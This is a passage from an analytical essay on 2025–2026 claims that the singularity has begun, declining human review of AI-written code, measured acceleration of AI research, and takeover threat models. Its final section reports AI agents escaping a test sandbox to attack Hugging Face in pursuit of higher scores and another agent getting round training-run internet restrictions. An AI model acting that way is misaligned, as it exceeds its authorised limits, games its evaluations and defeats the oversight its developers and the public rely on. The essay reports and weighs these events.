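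Some users had the chatbot write all their romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Yet in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and a classifier given only one conversation can't determine what the user would have decided alone. Still, the results make it harder to assume that people would at least keep making their own private decisions after a gradual takeover, since they could hand those decisions to AI voluntarily.

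At work, the clearest example comes from a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of its developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The paper's preferred estimate of the gain linked to AI is smaller, a factor of 1.46, because it excludes trends that affected everyone in the company.

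Developers normally read one another's changes before accepting them. This is what happened to that check:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

In about half of all changes, both before and after, a person approved the code without writing anything. The developers had partly moved from choosing to consenting. The share of changes that somebody later had to undo did not rise, so nothing obvious went wrong. That makes it harder to argue for more human review, just as the transport office's good timetables made reading them seem pointless.

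One company that wanted to use as much AI as possible is not typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very productive accounts may explain it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

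A Go player studies with AI to play better without it, while a developer under pressure to double his output has little reason to read AI-written code that nearly always works. Whether people keep the skills they would need to take authority back probably depends less on how good the AI is than on whether anyone still requires them to practise.

### Growiec on a good future

In January 2026 the economist Jakub Growiec asked what a good future under a superintelligence could look like. Like Hinton, he thinks almost any superintelligence would try to take control. He sees only one good outcome, in which it acts on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought for longer. He can't think of any concrete path to that outcome.

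Growiec doubts that anyone could write these wishes down, since people learn what they want partly by finding out what is possible. He guesses at them from what people have pursued so far, such as more resources, longer and healthier lives, and a better understanding of the world. People have also widened the circle of those whose interests count, from a band of about thirty to the nation and, at least in principle, to everyone. But Growiec suspects that this may have depended on the economic value of human thinking. If so, the circle could shrink again when machines think more cheaply than people do, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

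He would let AI develop as long as it complements human work and obeys people, and would allow further development only with proof that its goals match people's. He doesn't expect this plan to succeed, because nobody knows how capable a system must be to escape control, and people might find out only after one has escaped.

Growiec also believes that people generally try to control as much of their surroundings as they can. He therefore suspects that one of humanity's deepest wishes is not to lose control, so that even a bloodless takeover by a kind machine could make people miserable. If so, a machine that faithfully carried out humanity's deepest wishes would have to give control back.

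The conversations with Claude cast some doubt on his view of human nature. Sharma and colleagues point out that the high ratings may reflect a real desire to defer, and plenty of people are glad to let someone else decide. But people can enjoy a rest from decisions without wanting to give them up for good. A tourist may happily follow a guide around Rome for a week and still object if the guide stops them from leaving.

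## 2025 and 2026: claims that the singularity has begun

Vinge said he would be surprised if a greater-than-human intelligence appeared after 2030. On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The mathematician Klainerman (2026) quotes both and disagrees with them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* According to an opinion piece in Fair Observer, Musk posted in January 2026 that people had entered the singularity. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers, "The singularity is here."

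### What Musk, Altman and Clark mean

Musk's short posts don't define the singularity. If the comparison with a black hole were exact, neither he nor Altman could have noticed crossing the event horizon. But nobody can turn back after crossing it, and in that sense Altman was claiming that people could no longer stop the process.

The rest of his essay, "The Gentle Singularity", is much milder. He notes that people still die of disease. He expects AI to help scientists work faster and engineers build better AI. He calls the latter a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems, and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites itself without people. Vinge's singularity begins when somebody creates a superhuman intelligence, whereas Altman thinks it has begun while people still do much of the work. Altman goes on to recommend what they should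 do next, which is consistent with his claim because people may still be able to influence a process they can't reverse.

Clark explained his claim at greater length on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) prints the text. He describes the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up, and he thinks the most important consequence is faster progress. His evidence includes drug candidates, proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and laboratory equipment that AI systems can increasingly operate by themselves. He also says AI is now more capable than most software engineers.

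Clark quotes Vinge in support, but the passage is about progress driven by "greater-than-human intelligence", which Clark's own examples don't require. Clark expects human scientists to become more powerful by supervising hundreds or thousands of AI experts, while in Vinge's account people don't supervise for long.

Clark thinks the change could be fast. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes one of his figures, which comes from an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists. In it, American output grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or a little over 9% a year. China grew about that fast for three decades, but largely by adopting existing technology from elsewhere, while the United States would have to invent much of it. Clark admitted that the figure sounds absurd, according to the Polish broadcaster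 TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega*. The head of the IMF, Kristalina Georgieva, said in a speech that AI might add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if people managed it well.

Clark also advised governments to prepare through strict human control and a great deal of openness in biological research, where AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. He thinks people still control the technology but have only a few years to put safeguards in place. Such advice assumes that the future is partly foreseeable, as Bostrom's 1998 argument implies, so Clark accepts Vinge's claim about the speed of change but not the strong form of his claim that the future is unpredictable.

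### The speakers' commercial interests

All three men have a financial interest in persuading people that AI is about to transform the world. Clark gave his lecture less than five weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that investors pushed the shares 17% above the offer price.

However, Clark also said in Bangkok that companies can't be the only ones to make these decisions, according to EFE's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026). He had just signed an article in which 22 AI experts asked states to legislate against an "intelligence explosion". Such laws would restrict his company, though an established company may find them easier to bear than a new rival would. His interests are a good reason to look for independent evidence,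 but they don't show that he is wrong.

### Klainerman's reply

Klainerman accepts that AI systems already improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems, and some changes make it better at finding further changes. But people chose the goal and the tests. He compares this to attempts to make life in a laboratory, where chemists have produced many of a cell's components and functions separately but can't get all of them to sustain one another. A living cell doesn't need a chemist to redesign it, and a real intelligence explosion would likewise need computers, power and data, but no researchers.

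This is a fair test of Good's idea, and no current system passes it. That failure weakens Clark's claim less, because if AI lets a laboratory do two years of research in one, the research has sped up, even if the AI would make no progress on its own.

Klainerman also asks what loss function, the numerical score that training tries to improve, could lead a machine to discover calculus or evolution. Natural selection favored survival and reproduction, not mathematical discovery, yet it produced brains that discovered calculus. So a machine might become inventive without being scored on inventiveness, although evolution took a very long time and the example doesn't show that today's training methods would have the same result.

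Klainerman's argument is strongest on mathematics, his own subject. In September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, and in October it released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts. Klainerman thinks the Navier–Stokes solution, though technically impressive, teaches people little about real fluids. He compares two advances in nineteenth-century algebra. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the familiar kind solves equations of the fifth degree, and Évariste Galois then explained which equations have such formulas and why, by studying the symmetries of their solutions. Mathematicians still use Galois's theory widely but have almost forgotten Abel's proof. Klainerman thinks that even if machines did all the proving, people would still choose the questions and develop the concepts that make the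 answers worth having.

He doesn't show that machines will remain unable to do this. He also complains that AI produces papers much faster than mathematicians can check and understand them, which is close to what Clark means by the singularity.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. That figure doesn't measure speed, because Claude could lead a quarter of the projects while the other three-quarters slowed overall progress. A system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI that month. It still estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

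Growth in code output doesn't settle whether the singularity has begun either. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at the nonprofit METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. He still estimates that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher there could do, though some of his colleagues disagree.

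The most important newer figures come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their uncertainty, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how the result changes with the method:

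| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's figure from Anthropic's own index of test scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's figure when it includes other companies' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall range | 1.3 to 3 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's judgement that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

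Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but people who doubt the result have to rely on METR's judgment.

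### From twice the pace to superintelligence

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the software improvements that make better use of that power, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while computing power still contributes one, software must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast.

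Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and the computing matter equally, and the computing doesn't grow any faster than before, progress rises only with the square root of the work. Tripling it then takes nine times as much work. The same arithmetic gives very different results across METR's range:

| Overall speed-up | Software must improve faster by a factor of | Researchers' work must rise by a factor of |
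|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

Cotra estimates a factor of 4 to 9, and perhaps about 10 once she allows for the easiest improvements running out. She notes that this roughly matches informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster. METR considered those polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

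If better AI keeps making researchers faster, and faster researchers keep making better AI, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Yudkowsky described the same loop, with researchers who were themselves programs. The outcome still depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than improvements become harder to find. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

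OpenAI's data give less support to the extrapolation. OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* (2026) report in November, after one in September. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes OpenAI's data as richer than METR's. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress.

Its agents had nevertheless become much more useful. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks. On their own, the agents handled 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished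 models. Thorstad's point about the slowest part of a process applies here, since a researcher whose agent watches a training run all night may still spend the next day fixing code.

The report also covers who came up with the ideas. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

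The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts rely too heavily on tests that a computer can mark. Real research is messier. He says that from June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could reliably complete in their actual work grew much more slowly than forecasters had projected. His criticism also applies to METR's index. But results from tests and from actual work can differ without either being wrong, because a system may improve quickly at exercises with clear answers and slowly at deciding what to investigate.

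Acceleration doesn't by itself prove a feedback loop, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A single invention like that can speed up progress without making the next invention easier. In September Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

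So the evidence gives some support to Clark's claim, at least inside one company, but none of it shows that Good's explosion has started. Some forecasters expect it soon. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast five months earlier, and its co-founder Eli Lifland worried that humanity might lose control of its future "within three to 12 months". Mother Jones notes that even most people who worry about such extreme risks think the danger is more likely a few years away.

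### Who made the decisions in 2026

During the year, some AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped unnoticed from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The newsletter Telling the Future says the agents were trying to get better test scores. It also cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators might consider problematic.

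These agents made decisions that nobody wanted them to make. If they were trying to get better scores, they were pursuing a goal from their training in a way their developers hadn't foreseen. This shows that the developers failed to steer them, but it is weaker evidence of a takeover, because the developers could still stop them.

In August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September an agent got round the internet restrictions on a training run, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. People made all these decisions, and OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), states that people still set the research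 priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". Altman's comparison to an event horizon was therefore wrong about his own company, at least for now, because nobody can pause after crossing one.

The same events can also be read less comfortingly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after Reuters reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have fixed the problem in that time, or it may have felt unable to wait any longer, and outsiders can't easily tell which. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to improve their models more slowly and to give outside safety organisations access to them. He also called for international agreements on safety. Altman backed the proposal, and Musk posted "Dario is right." Yet METR found that Anthropic's own models were still improving at about twice their earlier pace in October.

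Amodei could sincerely want everyone to slow down while his company kept going, because a company that slows down alone may just fall behind. Vinge made the same argument about competition, but the competitors now say openly that they would prefer a slower race.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that faster research cycles leave less time to check a new model before it helps to build the next one. Suppose a safety team needs eight weeks to examine a model. If a new model arrives every twenty weeks, the team can finish in time. If one arrives every seven, the company must either wait or let the model work on its successor before the team has finished. People still make that choice, but a company that waits every time falls behind one that doesn't, and it falls further behind when research is faster.

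A company can try to resist this pressure by deciding in advance what it will do. Anthropic has set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make about two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In documents for its share sale, it said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The weakness of the arrangement is that Anthropic set the threshold, measures its own progress and decides how much of the evidence to publish.

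Outside inspection, which Vinge did not consider, could make it less risky for each company to slow down. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. METR takes no money from AI companies, but one co-author of its assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. Anthropic compares such evaluators to bank examiners, but METR's access still depends on company policy, while bank examiners don't need the bank's permission to come in.
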